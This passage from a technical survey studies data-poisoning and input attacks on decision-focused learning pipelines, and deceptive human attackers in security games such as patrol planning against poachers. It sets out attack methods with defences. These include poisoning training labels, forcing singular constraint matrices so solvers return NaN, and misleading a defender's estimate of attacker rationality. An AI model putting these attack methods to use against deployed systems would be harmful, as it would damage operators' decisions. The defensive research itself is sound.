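A pipeline that starts with a higher utility than another can lose more under attack and still not end up below it. If one pipeline starts at −0.05 and another at −0.5, and an attack forces both into a decision worth −0.8, the first loses 0.75 and the second only 0.3. In the portfolio problem, even a decision-focused pipeline that started at −0.094 could lose 0.226 before it fell to the level of the best unattacked two-stage pipeline. The comparison is less clear in the matching problem because the ranges of starting utilities overlap. A decision-focused pipeline that started at 2.65 was already below the best two-stage one.

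This explanation works best for strong attacks. In an unconstrained quadratic problem with Q equal to the identity matrix, a decision at distance e from the optimum loses e²/2 in utility. Moving it a further distance s in the same direction reduces utility by another es + s²/2. A move of 0.2 therefore reduces utility by 0.02 if the decision was optimal, but by 0.22 if it was already 1 away from the optimum. Under a weak attack, the better pipeline would lose less from the same move. If it loses more, its decisions must be moving further, perhaps because its weights respond more strongly to the altered data. Telling these cases apart would require comparing how far the decisions moved as well as the utilities after the attack.

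The portfolio utilities also depend little on investment returns. The shares sum to 1, so pᵀx cannot exceed the highest return of any single stock, which is rarely more than a few per cent in a day. Unless the returns were rescaled, a utility of −0.32 must come almost entirely from the risk penalty. Putting all the money into one stock gives xᵀQx = 1, while spreading it evenly over 50 unrelated stocks gives 0.02. The gap between the two pipelines therefore mainly reflects how well they diversified, and an attack that lowers utility by several tenths does so by making the portfolio riskier.

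### Why larger budgets gave weaker attacks

In the portfolio and matching problems, attacks with larger budgets often did less damage. This cannot mean that the pipeline becomes more robust when the attacker has more freedom. If every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a large one, then

min over the large budget of L_adv ≤ min over the small budget of L_adv

An attacker with a larger budget can always reuse the data found with a smaller one, so if the larger budget gives a worse attack, the search has missed a better one.

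The carrier's example shows one way this can happen. Suppose the attacker can change only the last feature, which is 4, and starts the search from a random value within the budget. In the attacker's smoothed copy of the problem, the division of the load changes with B's predicted cost only when that cost is between 8 and 12. With a budget of 0.5, every starting value from 3.5 to 4.5 puts the cost in that range, and the search can lower the feature until the pipeline chooses A. With a budget of 4, the search can start anywhere between 0 and 8. Starting values above about 5.3 put the predicted cost below 8, where the gradient is zero, so about a third of the searches never move, even though the value 3.5 would still have worked.

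With a larger budget, the attacker can also overfit the poisoned data to one simulated training run, so that the data do less harm when the operator trains from other starting weights. To guard against a failed search, the attacker can start each larger-budget search from the best attack found with a smaller budget and keep whichever of the two attacks does more damage. To guard against overfitting as well, the attacker would have to compare them on fresh training runs.

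Weak attacks on image classifiers have also misled researchers. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) dismissed the attacks of Muñoz-González and colleagues on neural networks as ineffective because they lowered accuracy by less than 1%. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu and colleagues, 2022) then obtained effective attacks by using second-order information and computing tens of thousands of poisoned records together instead of one at a time. The earlier failures were therefore weak evidence that neural networks were robust, and the unreliable attacks on decision-focused pipelines are likewise weak evidence that those pipelines are robust.

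Showing that a pipeline is robust requires covering every change within the attacker's budget. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) calculates bounds on the model's weights at each training step that hold for every possible poisoned run. In one of its tests, the weights stayed close to those of the clean run under actual attacks, but the bounds were wider, so the worst case could lie anywhere between the two. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) avoids this gap by putting the altered data, the training steps and the attacker's goal into a single optimisation problem, for fixed starting weights and a fixed order of records. To certify a pipeline's decisions, either approach would also have to account for the optimiser.

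### How far the results generalise

Five seeds are too few to establish small differences. If two attacks were equally strong, one would still do more damage than the other in all five seeds once in 16 times by chance. Zhang and colleagues, who studied random label noise, used 100 seeds in their main experiments, and the differences between some of their training methods were only a few per cent. Kinsey's broad findings, such as the weakness of the MetaPoison attacks in all three problems, are more reliable than any ranking of pipelines by vulnerability.

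The conclusions are also limited because the models were small, which made their training easier to differentiate, and the attacker had full knowledge. Even when attacks were transferred from a two-stage to a decision-focused pipeline, the experiments assumed that the attacker had the training data and knew the optimisation problem. An attacker who had to guess the constraints, or whose changes had to pass a data check, might do worse.

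No replication from 2025 or 2026 appears to exist. Related work has mostly turned to other kinds of corruption. Farhat, who cites the 2022 study, altered the inputs to trained models, and Zhang and colleagues added random noise to labels. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* still states that decision-focused training typically assumes uncontaminated data.

The closest later experiment is by Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025), in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*. They poisoned neural networks that output decisions directly, much like the simple joint model. The networks decide how much each power plant should generate to meet demand at the lowest cost without exceeding the limits of the grid. The training data were 200 simulated cases on a standard test grid, and the attacker changed the recorded demand by up to 75%. The three methods in the comparison differ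 in how they handle the constraints:

| Method | Treatment of constraints | Cost error, clean | Cost error, poisoned | Violation, clean | Violation, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Training loss penalises violations | 0.11 | 2.20 | 0.06 | 30.0 |
| DC3 | Gradient steps correct the output | 0.02 | 2.77 | 0.10 | 33.3 |
| LOOP-LC | A mapping keeps the output feasible | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

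The cost error is expressed as a fraction of the optimal cost, and the violation is the average distance from the feasible region. Poisoning affected LOOP-LC by far the least, although its cost error still almost tripled. Agah and colleagues suggest that the most resilient networks strictly enforce the constraints and account for the resulting errors during training. The simple joint model also enforces its constraints and lost little performance, but the budgets and attack methods differed too much for either result to confirm the other.

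The attack is simpler than Kinsey's. It changes the training inputs in the direction that increases the current model's error, without calculating how retraining on them will change the model. The damage grew with the size of the changes and levelled off once every input had reached its limit. Agah and colleagues did not compare the attack with random changes of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the choice of direction rather than from altering demand by 75%. They considered such changes hard to detect because most of the input values were small. But total generation equals total demand in this type of grid model, so if the attacker changes the demand and leaves the recorded generation alone, an operator could find many of the altered records by comparing the two totals.

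## How the two kinds of pipeline respond to label errors and altered inputs

In most research on the robustness of decision-focused learning, researchers let the true parameters change after training, alter the inputs of a trained model, or add random noise to the labels, rather than poison the training data. Their experiments show how much worse decisions become when a prediction is wrong, but not how easily an attacker could cause the wrong prediction by changing training records.

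The carrier's two pipelines show why the two kinds of evidence can differ. When trained on clean records, the least-squares pipeline has a slope of 2 and the decision-focused pipeline has a slope of 1.99. If someone falsifies the input on the target day, raising it from 4.8 to 5.03, both choose route A, so this test shows no difference in their robustness. However, raising the last training label by 0.63 changes only the least-squares pipeline's route.

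### Labels that drift after training

A hospital orders beds for the demand it predicts, and a new variant of a virus then raises the demand. Johnson-Yu, Finocchiaro and colleagues, in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Predict-Then-Optimize Frameworks*, study the worst case of such label drift. Let f be a utility. An imaginary adversary sees the decision x and moves the true parameter by at most r, in the most harmful direction:

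ε\*(x, θ) = argmin over ‖ε‖ ≤ r of f(x, θ + ε)

The adversary never touches the training data or the prediction.

Both robust learners anticipate this drift while training:

Robust two-stage: min over w of Σᵢ ‖θ̂ᵢ − (θᵢ + εᵢ\*)‖²

Robust decision-focused: max over w of Σᵢ f(x\*(θ̂ᵢ), θᵢ + εᵢ\*)

where θ̂ᵢ = g(uᵢ, w) and εᵢ\* is the worst drift for the decision x\*(θ̂ᵢ). Each is a Stackelberg game, with the learner as leader and the adversary as follower. Johnson-Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Robustness in Decision-Focused Learning as a Stackelberg Game*, describe the decision-focused game as zero-sum, because the adversary loses exactly what the learner gains. The two-stage game is general-sum, because the learner wants a small squared error while the adversary wants a bad decision.

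For each record, the training algorithm makes a prediction, solves for the decision, searches for the worst drift by projected gradient descent from several starting points, and then updates the weights. The robust two-stage learner therefore also has to call the optimiser during training, but does not have to differentiate the solution.

In the hospital experiment, a learner can improve its worst-case utility by ordering more beds than the expected demand. Utility is 0.93 if the beds match demand, 0.33 if demand is 3 units higher, and 0.90 if it is 3 units lower. With r = 3, ordering exactly the expected demand gives a worst-case utility of 0.33, while ordering about 1.5 units more raises it to 0.87.

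The performance bounds assume a fully expressive model, one that can give each record any prediction without affecting the others, and that makes no generalisation error. They also assume that the utility changes by at most L for each unit of change in the decision or the parameter. Let R be the utility of the best decision without drift minus the utility of the actual decision after the worst drift. Then

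0 ≤ R(robust decision-focused) ≤ R(robust two-stage) ≤ 2L‖θ̂ − θ‖ + Lr

where θ̂ is the robust two-stage prediction. The middle inequality holds by definition, since the robust decision-focused learner minimises R directly. For the upper bound, suppose first that θ̂ were the truth, so that x\*(θ̂) would be at least as good as x\*(θ). Replacing θ̂ with θ changes the utility of x\*(θ) by at most L‖θ̂ − θ‖. Replacing it with the drifted parameter changes the utility of x\*(θ̂) by at most L(‖θ̂ − θ‖ + r). Adding the two gives the bound.

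Johnson-Yu and colleagues also argue that the robust two-stage learner can be strictly worse, but their proof assumes that its best prediction is θ itself, which is false in the hospital problem. If the learner predicts θ there, the worst drift raises demand by 3 and the squared error is 9. Predicting one unit more leaves the worst drift unchanged and reduces the squared error to 4. The error keeps falling until the prediction is about 1.5 above θ, where the adversary would start to lower demand instead. Both robust learners therefore order the same number of beds. They also agree, ties aside, whenever the game has an equilibrium in which neither side gains by changing its move. The two-stage learner can then predict the drifted label with zero error, and the best decision for that label is the equilibrium decision. The theory gives little reason to expect a gap between the two learners when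 the model is fully expressive.

According to a further theorem, anticipating drift can help such a model only if the utility is asymmetric, meaning that drift harms the best decision more in some directions than in others. The proof assumes that the utility is quasiconvex in the true parameter, which rules out a peak in the middle, like the one in the hospital's utility where demand equals supply. Without this assumption, the claim can be false. Suppose one decision is worth 10 without drift and 4 after drift in either direction, while another is always worth 8. Drift in either direction harms the first decision equally, but a learner who expects drift should still choose the second.

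The experiments used models too simple to fit the data fully and covered four problems with 30 random seeds each. The robust learners trained with the same r used in the test.

- **Hospital beds.** Both decision-focused learners beat both two-stage learners. The robust decision-focused learner also beat the standard one at r = 3, 4 and 5, with p-values below 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.00001.
- **Choosing the most valuable resource.** Both decision-focused learners again did better. Robust training mainly reduced the variance between runs, with p-values below 0.00001 at r = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.
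- **Portfolios.** The robust learners beat the standard ones, and the robust decision-focused learner gained most.
- **Placing advertisements.** All four learners performed similarly, with decision-focused learning slightly ahead.

In the first two problems, even standard decision-focused learning beat the robust two-stage learner. It had learned to overestimate demand for beds because the utility penalises shortages more than spare beds. The spare beds also helped when demand drifted upwards. Its predictions were less accurate than those of the two-stage learners in all four problems.

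Johnson-Yu and colleagues had not expected the portfolio result, because they classed that problem as symmetric. But the worst drift in returns lowers a portfolio's return by r‖x‖, which is r if all the money is in one stock and about 0.14r if it is spread evenly over 50, so anticipating drift favours diversification. In the resource problem, the adversary can lower by r the value of whichever resource the learner picks, so anticipating drift should not change the best choice, although they classed this problem as asymmetric.

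Some of this protection would also apply against poisoning. The hospital's utility depends only on the difference between beds and demand, so an attacker who lowers the order by 3 does the same harm as drift that raises demand by 3. A margin of 1.5 would keep the utility at 0.87 instead of 0.33, as long as the poisoned data did not also remove the margin. The experiments do not show how many records an attacker would have to change to lower the order by 3.

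*Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) covers gradual change without an adversary. In its simulations, learners that used decision quality to update their models as new costs arrived did better than a prediction-focused baseline in both stable and changing environments.

### Altered inputs to a trained model

Farhat compared ten decision-focused methods with a two-stage baseline by altering the inputs of trained models. The attack takes a single step: it changes every feature by the same amount s, up or down, in whichever direction raises a chosen loss:

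ε = s · sign(∇ᵤ loss)

One version of the attack raises the prediction error and the other raises the regret. Farhat used attack sizes of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.15 and averaged each result over ten trials. The true gradient of the regret is often zero, so Farhat computed the regret attack on each method with the approximation that method used in training.

All three problems have linear objectives. In the knapsack problem, a linear model predicts the value of 48 half-hour periods on the Irish electricity market, and the optimiser picks the best set within a capacity of 60 or 120. In the portfolio problem, a linear model predicts synthetic asset returns, and the optimiser maximises the return within a limit on risk. In the third problem, a convolutional network reads a map from the video game Warcraft and predicts the cost of crossing each cell, and the optimiser finds the shortest path.

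On the knapsack problem, models with low regret before the attack resisted the prediction attack best and the regret attack worst, while models with high initial regret showed the opposite pattern. The SPO+ loss followed the first pattern at both knapsack capacities. DBB and IMLE, which learn by re-solving the problem with perturbed costs, were robust overall at both capacities.

Farhat attributes the reversal to what each model has learned. A model with low regret predicts values that lead to good decisions, so an attack that does not target decisions does it little harm. The regret attack relies on what the model has learned about which decisions are good, so an attacker gets little guidance from a model that has not learned this.

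The one-item knapsack, with true values of 2.5 and 3, suggests a geometric reason for the first half. If a model predicts 1.5 and 3, it leads to the right choice. An attack on prediction error tends to push a prediction further from the true value. Here that would lower the first item's predicted value, and the choice would remain right. An attack on regret would instead raise the first item's predicted value and lower the second's.

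The second half may partly reflect Farhat's choice to measure robustness by the change from the initial regret. As in Kinsey's experiments, a model that already decides badly has less room to get worse. Farhat also computed each attack with the method's own approximation, so a method with a poor approximation gets a weak attack and looks robust. Testing every model against attacks computed on the others would help separate these effects.

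The two-stage model was among the most robust at capacity 120, but Farhat tested it only against the prediction attack because the model has no approximate regret loss of its own. Farhat could have obtained one by smoothing a private copy of the optimisation problem. The benchmark therefore does not show which kind of pipeline better resists an attack aimed at its decisions.

On the other two problems, all the methods resisted both attacks fairly well, and their predictions were close to the true values. Farhat therefore hypothesised that models are more vulnerable if they make good decisions but their predictions are far from the true values. The shortest-path results also fit this hypothesis, since a method called MAP had the largest prediction error and was harmed most by both attacks.

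Three problems are weak support, because they also differ in their predictors, features and feasible decisions. An attack of size 0.15 need not be equally severe on weather data and on pixels. Prediction error is also a flawed measure of exposure, because in a problem with a linear objective, multiplying all the predicted costs by ten leaves every decision unchanged, on both unaltered and altered inputs. The prediction error becomes much larger, but the model is as robust as before.

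A pipeline's resistance to altered inputs depends on how far the input must move before the prediction crosses a boundary between decisions. Greater prediction error can shorten or lengthen that distance. A carrier's model with a slope of 2.05 chooses correctly on all four training records but switches to route A when an input of 4.8 is raised by 0.15, whereas the model with the accurate slope of 2 does not switch. In the one-item knapsack, the inaccurate prediction (1.5, 3) is about 1.06 from the boundary and the perfectly accurate one only 0.35. Decision-focused training can, but need not, leave a model close to a boundary, because regret is zero everywhere on the correct side.

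Kortmann and Cramer (2026) also found that the direction of an error matters more than its size in a two-stage pipeline. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, they attacked a neural network that predicts German electricity prices. A factory uses the predictions to schedule production in cheap hours. The attacker altered the network's inputs, such as the wind and solar forecasts. One attack simply increased the prediction error. The other pushed the price forecast towards an inverted version of the day's prices, so that cheap hours looked expensive and expensive hours looked cheap.

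When the changes were small enough to be hard to notice, the factory kept about 90% of its savings over constant production. A different attack could reduce the savings further, because neither of these used the scheduling problem to choose the direction of its changes. Kortmann and Cramer recommend that future attacks do so. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* also studies altered inputs, but it compares standard decision-focused training with a version that accounts for them, not with a two-stage pipeline.

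### Inputs that make the optimiser fail

An attacker may want to stop the pipeline from producing a usable decision. In the systems that *Beyond NaN* attacks, a neural network predicts the constraints Ax = b, with or without the objective. The attacker, who knows the network's weights, makes A singular, and the solver returns "not a number", which can pass into any software that uses the decision.

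The paper tests three ways of finding such an input. The first targets a matrix with a row or column of zeros, the second targets the nearest singular matrix, and the third raises the condition number. The table gives the percentage of attacks that produced an undefined output.

| Test | Row or column of zeros | Nearest singular matrix | Higher condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 40 × 50 matrix | 100 | 0.67 | 85.33 |
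| Synthetic, 50 × 50 matrix | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Sudoku with irregular regions | 100 | 6.67 | 53.33 |
| Speed planning for a car | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The nearest singular matrix is in theory the easiest target, but rounding errors make the computed matrix slightly non-singular. Attempts to raise the condition number often stall at a high value that still doesn't break the solver.

The remedy is a layer between the network and the optimiser. It computes the singular values of A, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches different directions, and raises any below σ_max/B to that level, where σ_max is the largest singular value and B is a limit the operator chooses. The condition number can then never exceed B. (The printed algorithm takes a minimum where it needs a maximum.) None of the attacks succeeded with B set to 2, 10, 100 or 200.

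The layer also often improved performance on clean data. In the Sudoku test, the share of correct cells rose from 91% to between 93% and 96%. In speed planning, the average loss fell from 7,929 to 6.64 with B = 2, because the unprotected model sometimes failed badly even without an attack. But in the synthetic test with a square matrix, B = 10 raised the loss from 4.43 to 11.53, so the limit B needs tuning.

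The layer always returns an answer, but the answer may be wrong. Suppose an attack turns the constraints into x₁ = 1 and 0 · x₂ = 1, which no decision can satisfy. With B = 100, the layer replaces the zero with 0.01 or −0.01, so x₂ becomes 100 or −100. The operator then receives a possibly dangerous value instead of an error.

Solvers can also return wrong answers without warning. *Beyond NaN* reports that Qpth, the library used in Kinsey's experiments, did this when a problem's inequality constraints had no solution. Another solver reported the same problem as infeasible. Checking every decision against its constraints would catch this error.

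These are test-time attacks, but according to the paper, such inputs also stop training abruptly if they appear in the training data. Only end-to-end pipelines have this weakness, since a two-stage pipeline doesn't call the optimiser during training. One record could be enough, because an undefined gradient makes every weight it updates undefined. The record would have to make A singular for the weights at some point in training, which is harder than doing so for fixed weights. The operator would also notice the failure, so the attack suits someone who wants to block an update more than someone who wants a particular decision.

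### Random noise in the training labels

Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the labels of 30% of the training records for random linear programmes and 20% for shortest-path problems. They mainly studied a method of reweighting records, but they also compared ordinary least squares with a model that starts from the least-squares fit and then trains further on the SPO+ loss. The table shows average regret on clean test data, where lower is better. Regret is comparable only within a row.

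| Problem | Least squares | With further SPO+ training | Least squares, all labels clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random linear programmes | 0.356 | 0.367 | 0.279 |
| Shortest path, linear costs | 1.003 | 1.004 | 0.851 |
| Shortest path, costs of degree 2 | 0.572 | 0.541 | 0.397 |
| Shortest path, costs of degree 4 | 0.348 | 0.320 | 0.234 |

When the linear predictor could represent the true costs, SPO+ training did not help. When the true costs were curved, it lowered regret by about 5% and 8%. Decision-focused learning has the same advantage on clean data when the predictor is too simple, so these gains don't necessarily mean it tolerates noise better. The SPO+ stage also used only a small set of clean records, so the experiment does not show how the SPO+ loss itself responds to noisy labels.

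Random noise is also a much milder test than poisoning. In the carrier's example, an attacker can make the least-squares pipeline switch to route A by raising all four labels by 4.2%. If each label is instead equally likely to be 4.2% too high or too low, the pipeline switches only when all four are too high, which happens one time in 16.

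## Poisoning by an opponent whose behaviour is the training data

Poachers can poison the records that rangers use to plan patrols by changing where they poach. Researchers model patrol planning as a security game, in which a defender divides a limited number of patrols among several targets and attackers then choose where to strike. Kinsey's *An Exploration of Decision Making Models in the Face of Untrusted Data* describes two deployed systems. The US Coast Guard used PROTECT to plan port patrols, and parks in Uganda and Malaysia used PAWS against poachers. PAWS fits a model of poachers' choices to past records and then optimises the patrols, so it is a two-stage pipeline. All the attacks in this section are deliberate poisoning.

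### Learning how attackers choose targets

The defender's decision x lists the probability xᵢ that a patrol covers each target i. An attacker receives Rᵢ at an uncovered target and a lower payoff Pᵢ at a covered one, so the expected utility of attacking target i is Uᵢ = xᵢPᵢ + (1 − xᵢ)Rᵢ. The defender has separate payoffs, which need not be the negatives of the attacker's.

Real attackers don't always pick the best target. The quantal response model, which PROTECT used, assumes that they choose better targets more often:

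qᵢ(x; λ) = exp(λUᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λUⱼ)

Here qᵢ is the probability of an attack on target i, and λ measures how rational the attackers are. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows they concentrate on the target that is best for them. Unlike a travel time, qᵢ depends on the decision, because attackers respond to the patrols.

The defender estimates λ by maximum likelihood. If zᵢᵐ is the number of recorded attacks on target i while patrol plan xᵐ was in force, the learned λ maximises

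Σₘ Σᵢ zᵢᵐ log qᵢ(xᵐ; λ)

At the learned λ, the derivative is zero, so the average utility that the model predicts equals the average utility of the targets that attackers chose. The defender then picks the patrol plan with the highest expected utility against attackers with that λ.

A defender can also train the behaviour model end to end. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) compared this with two-stage training on the choices of human subjects, in games with 8 or 24 targets. End-to-end training gave better results except with fewer than 10 training games in the 8-target setting, and its largest advantage was 33%. The comparison did not include deception, and the attacks described below all target two-stage defenders.

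### What one deceptive attacker can do

*Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games* (Nguyen, Sinha and He, 2020) introduced a model with one deceptive attacker among several honest ones. All the attackers have the same payoffs, which the defender knows. The honest attackers follow quantal response with a fixed λ_true. The deceiver is fully rational. It makes misleading attacks while the defender collects data, then attacks the best target once the defender has settled on a plan. The defender fits a single λ to all the attacks, because defenders such as wildlife rangers usually can't tell which poacher set a snare.

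Let nᵢᵐ be the number of honest attacks, and let f be the number of deceptive attacks allowed per honest one. The deceiver solves

max over z of U(x\*(z)), subject to

zᵢᵐ ≥ nᵢᵐ for every target i and plan m

Σᵢ zᵢᵐ ≤ (1 + f) Σᵢ nᵢᵐ for every plan m

where x\*(z) is the plan that the defender adopts after learning from z, and U is the utility of the best target under that plan. The first constraint means that the deceiver can add attacks but cannot remove other people's.

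Suppose poachers work in two areas, worth 1 and 3 to them, and the rangers collect data before patrols begin. With λ_true = 0.5, the honest poachers choose area 2 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731. If f = 0.2, the deceiver adds 20 attacks to every 100 honest ones. Putting them all in area 2 raises its share of attacks to 93.1/120 = 0.776 and the learned λ to 0.62. Putting them all in area 1 lowers area 2's share to 73.1/120 = 0.609 and the learned λ to 0.22. Splitting them can produce any learned λ between these two values.

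The deceiver can lower λ by 0.28 but raise it by only 0.12. Starting from 100 honest attacks, one extra attack on area 1 lowers λ by about 0.019, while one on area 2 raises it by about 0.007. Area 1's utility is further from the average, so an attack there changes the average more.

The deceiver would want a low λ because it draws the patrol away from the area that is more profitable for poachers. Suppose the rangers have one patrol for two areas, and a poacher who meets it gets nothing. Area 2 is the more profitable one, but area 1 has the rarer animals, so the rangers lose 2 from an attack in area 1 and only 1 from an attack in area 2. If they believe that poachers choose almost at random, which is what a low λ means, they mostly guard area 1 and leave area 2 open.

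| Deceiver's attacks during learning | Learned λ | Patrol time in area 2 | Deceiver's later gain per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in area 2, the honest choice | 0.62 | 40% | 1.79 |
| Same split as the other poachers | 0.50 | 37% | 1.89 |
| All in area 1 | 0.22 | 15% | 2.54 |

Each deceptive attack earns 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2, while each later attack earns 0.75 more than it would have after honest play. Deception therefore raises the deceiver's total payoff only if they make at least 2.7 later attacks for every deceptive one. The objective above counts only payoffs after learning, so it leaves out this loss.

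### The range of values that the deceiver can induce

Butler, Nguyen and Sinha (2021), in *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*, proved that the example is typical. For any number of targets and patrol plans, the values of λ that the deceiver can induce form an interval. Let U(x; λ) be the average utility that quantal response predicts under plan x, let Nₘ be the number of honest attacks under plan m, and let U_best and U_worst be the utilities of the best and worst targets. The upper end of the interval, λ_max, is the unique solution of

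Σₘ Nₘ [U(xᵐ; λ_true) + f · U_best(xᵐ) − (1 + f) · U(xᵐ; λ_max)] = 0

The lower end, λ_min, solves the same equation with U_worst in place of U_best. In the example, the honest average is 2.462, so the average must be (2.462 + 0.2 × 3)/1.2 = 2.552 at the upper end and (2.462 + 0.2 × 1)/1.2 = 2.218 at the lower end. These averages put the upper end at 0.62 and the lower end at 0.22.

The proof depends on U(x; λ) increasing with λ. Its derivative with respect to λ is the variance of the utilities under the predicted choices, which is positive unless all targets are equally good. The deceiver gets the highest average utility by putting every available attack on the best target, and the lowest by putting them all on the worst. Every average in between is also possible if attack counts can be fractional, and each average gives exactly one λ.

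If λ_true rises, both ends of the interval rise or stay the same. The λ that the deceiver chooses also never falls, because the deceiver is maximising the same function of λ over an interval that has moved up.

The theorem also simplifies the attack. The patrol plan depends on the records only through λ, so the deceiver can calculate the two ends of the interval and search for the best λ between them. Before this result, Nguyen and colleagues used projected gradient descent to search over all the attack counts. Their algorithm, GAMBO, uses implicit differentiation twice, once for the effect of the attacks on λ and once for the effect of λ on the patrol plan. The second step is difficult because the patrol problem is not convex. They proved that the problem still has a unique solution for each λ, and converted it into a convex problem whose KKT conditions they could differentiate.

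The tests of GAMBO used games with 40 targets and random payoffs, and each data point averaged more than 3,000 games. The defender learned from five random patrol plans, each with 50 honest attacks. The deceiver drove the learned λ to a very low value, and both its gain and the defender's loss were significant. The deceiver's gain grew with its share of the attacks and shrank as the honest attackers became more rational. GAMBO solved games with 200 targets in about ten minutes.

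### Working back to the honest attackers

Butler and colleagues proposed a defence, also presented in Kinsey's dissertation, that reverses the deceiver's calculation. The defender knows f and the payoffs, so it can compute the λ that the deceiver would induce for any assumed λ_true. Since this induced value never falls as λ_true rises, the values of λ_true that match the observed λ form an interval, and binary search can find its ends.

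To find the upper end, the defender starts with a range from 0 to a large number M and tries the midpoint r. If the deceiver would induce a λ no higher than the observed one when λ_true = r, the upper end is at least r, so the search continues in the upper half. Otherwise it continues in the lower half. A second search finds the lower end. Each step requires solving the deceiver's whole problem once.

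In the poaching example, the deceiver always wants the rangers to learn the lowest possible λ. That value is 0.22 only if λ_true is 0.5, so rangers who learn 0.22 can recover λ_true exactly. They can only narrow λ_true to an interval when several values of it lead the deceiver to the same choice. For example, if the rangers don't allow λ to be negative, the deceiver can push the learned value to zero whenever λ_true is at most 0.20. Rangers who learn λ = 0 then know only that λ_true lies between 0 and 0.20.

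This precision depends on the deceiver behaving optimally. If the deceiver could have divided the 20 attacks in any way, a learned value of 0.22 would be consistent with any λ_true from 0.06 to 0.5. A deceiver who makes mistakes, or has a goal the defender doesn't know about, can therefore make the search return the wrong interval.

#### Small samples

The example has so far assumed that the honest attacks match the model's probabilities exactly, which doesn't happen in small samples. With 50 honest attacks, chance alone typically moves the share in area 2 by about 0.06 in either direction. This moves the estimated λ to between 0.35 and 0.67, so the uncertainty from chance is nearly as large as that from deception.

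Kinsey deals with this by generating each honest attack from a random number between 0 and 1 that does not depend on λ. The targets, ordered from worst to best, divide this range into segments as long as their attack probabilities, and the attack falls on the target whose segment contains the number. At λ = 0.5, a number below 0.269 produces an attack on area 1, and a higher number produces an attack on area 2. Raising λ moves the boundary down, so a fixed number can switch only to a better target. For any fixed set of numbers, the average utility therefore never falls as λ rises, so the theorem also holds for small samples.

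The defender doesn't know which random numbers produced the real attacks, so Kinsey repeats the search with ten random sets and takes the smallest interval that covers all ten results. The method discards samples that are too far from the expected distribution and allows a small tolerance in the comparisons. The interval may still not contain λ_true.

#### Choosing the patrols

The defender then looks for the plan that does best in the worst case over the interval. For each target j that the deceiver might attack, the defender solves

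max over x of f · U_def,j(xⱼ) + V, subject to

Uⱼ(xⱼ) ≥ Uᵢ(xᵢ) for every target i

V ≤ Σᵢ qᵢ(x; λ) · U_def,i(xᵢ) for every λ in a grid over the interval

along with the limits on patrols. U_def,i is the defender's expected utility from an attack on target i. The first constraint makes j the deceiver's best target, and V is the utility from the honest attackers in the worst case. The defender solves one such problem per target and keeps the best plan. Other pipelines can use worst-case optimisation too, but here the interval comes from a model of the attacker.

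In the poaching example, the patrol spends 44% of its time in area 2 under this plan. The deceiver then gains 1.67 per attack, less than the 1.79 from playing honestly against rangers who take no precautions.

#### Results

Kinsey tested the defence on more than 200 random games for each data point, again with five patrol plans and 50 honest attacks per plan. The main games had 20 targets and enough patrols to cover a fifth of them. One set of tests fixed λ_true at 0.4 and varied the deceiver's share of all attacks. Another fixed that share at 30% (f ≈ 0.43) and varied λ_true.

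The defence significantly raised the defender's utility and lowered the deceiver's. As the deceiver's share of the attacks grew, the defender's utility fell steeply without the defence and much more gradually with it. The deceiver's utility also fell as its share grew, because the defender gives more weight to a rational attacker who makes more of the attacks. The trends were the same in games with 30 targets. The interval for λ_true widened as either the deceiver's share or λ_true increased.

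The binary search takes most of the time. With M = 100 and a precision of 0.01, for example, each search needs 14 steps, so running two searches for each of ten random sets means solving the deceiver's problem 280 times. Running time grew linearly with the number of targets and was longest when the deceiver made about 30% of the attacks. The final optimisation solved games with 500 targets in less than ten minutes, but the binary search reached its 100-minute limit on games with far fewer targets.

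### What the defence assumes

The defender has to know f, and Kinsey leaves the case of an unknown f to future work. In the poaching example, where λ_true is 0.5, rangers working from the same records would estimate it as 0.35 if they assumed f = 0.1 and as 0.88 if they assumed f = 0.4. Kinsey suggests that a security force might have intelligence about the deceiver's capabilities, or might estimate them by comparing new data with old.

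A single λ also has to describe all the honest attackers. In a richer model that PAWS used, attackers weigh patrol coverage, rewards and penalties separately. Another, called CAPTURE, includes terrain and past behaviour. These models have several parameters, so the ordering that the binary search relies on no longer applies directly.

Reducing the records to one number also discards evidence of deception. Suppose three areas are worth 1, 2 and 3, and λ_true is 0.5. Out of 100 honest attacks, the areas receive about 19, 31 and 51 respectively. If the deceiver adds 20 attacks on the least valuable area, its total rises to about 39, more than the middle area receives. Quantal response with a positive λ never predicts more attacks on a less valuable area, so a defender who checked the model's fit could become suspicious. To avoid this, the deceiver would have to imitate the attack pattern of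 a less rational population, which would limit how far the estimated λ could move.

Attackers can also deceive by pretending to value different targets. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies defenders who learn an attacker's payoffs from its responses. It finds that manipulation normally leads the defender to the maximin plan, the one with the best worst-case result. The defender can compute that plan without any information about the attacker, so the learning achieves nothing. As a remedy, the defender can commit in advance to a rule that assigns a plan to each set of payoffs it might learn.

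Kinsey's defence also limits how far each side reasons about the other. A level-1 defender trusts the data, a level-2 deceiver exploits such a defender, and a level-2 defender corrects for that deceiver. A full equilibrium would require each side to anticipate the other without limit. Kinsey considers this impractical because the defender has no prior information about the honest attackers and would need to compute an equilibrium for every possible λ_true. Studies of human players also find that most reason only a few levels deep. But a poacher who knew about the defence might deceive differently, and the experiments did not test this. Knowing about the defence wouldn't help the poacher in the two-area example, because a lower learned λ still leads the rangers to patrol area 2 less.

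### Deception over several rounds

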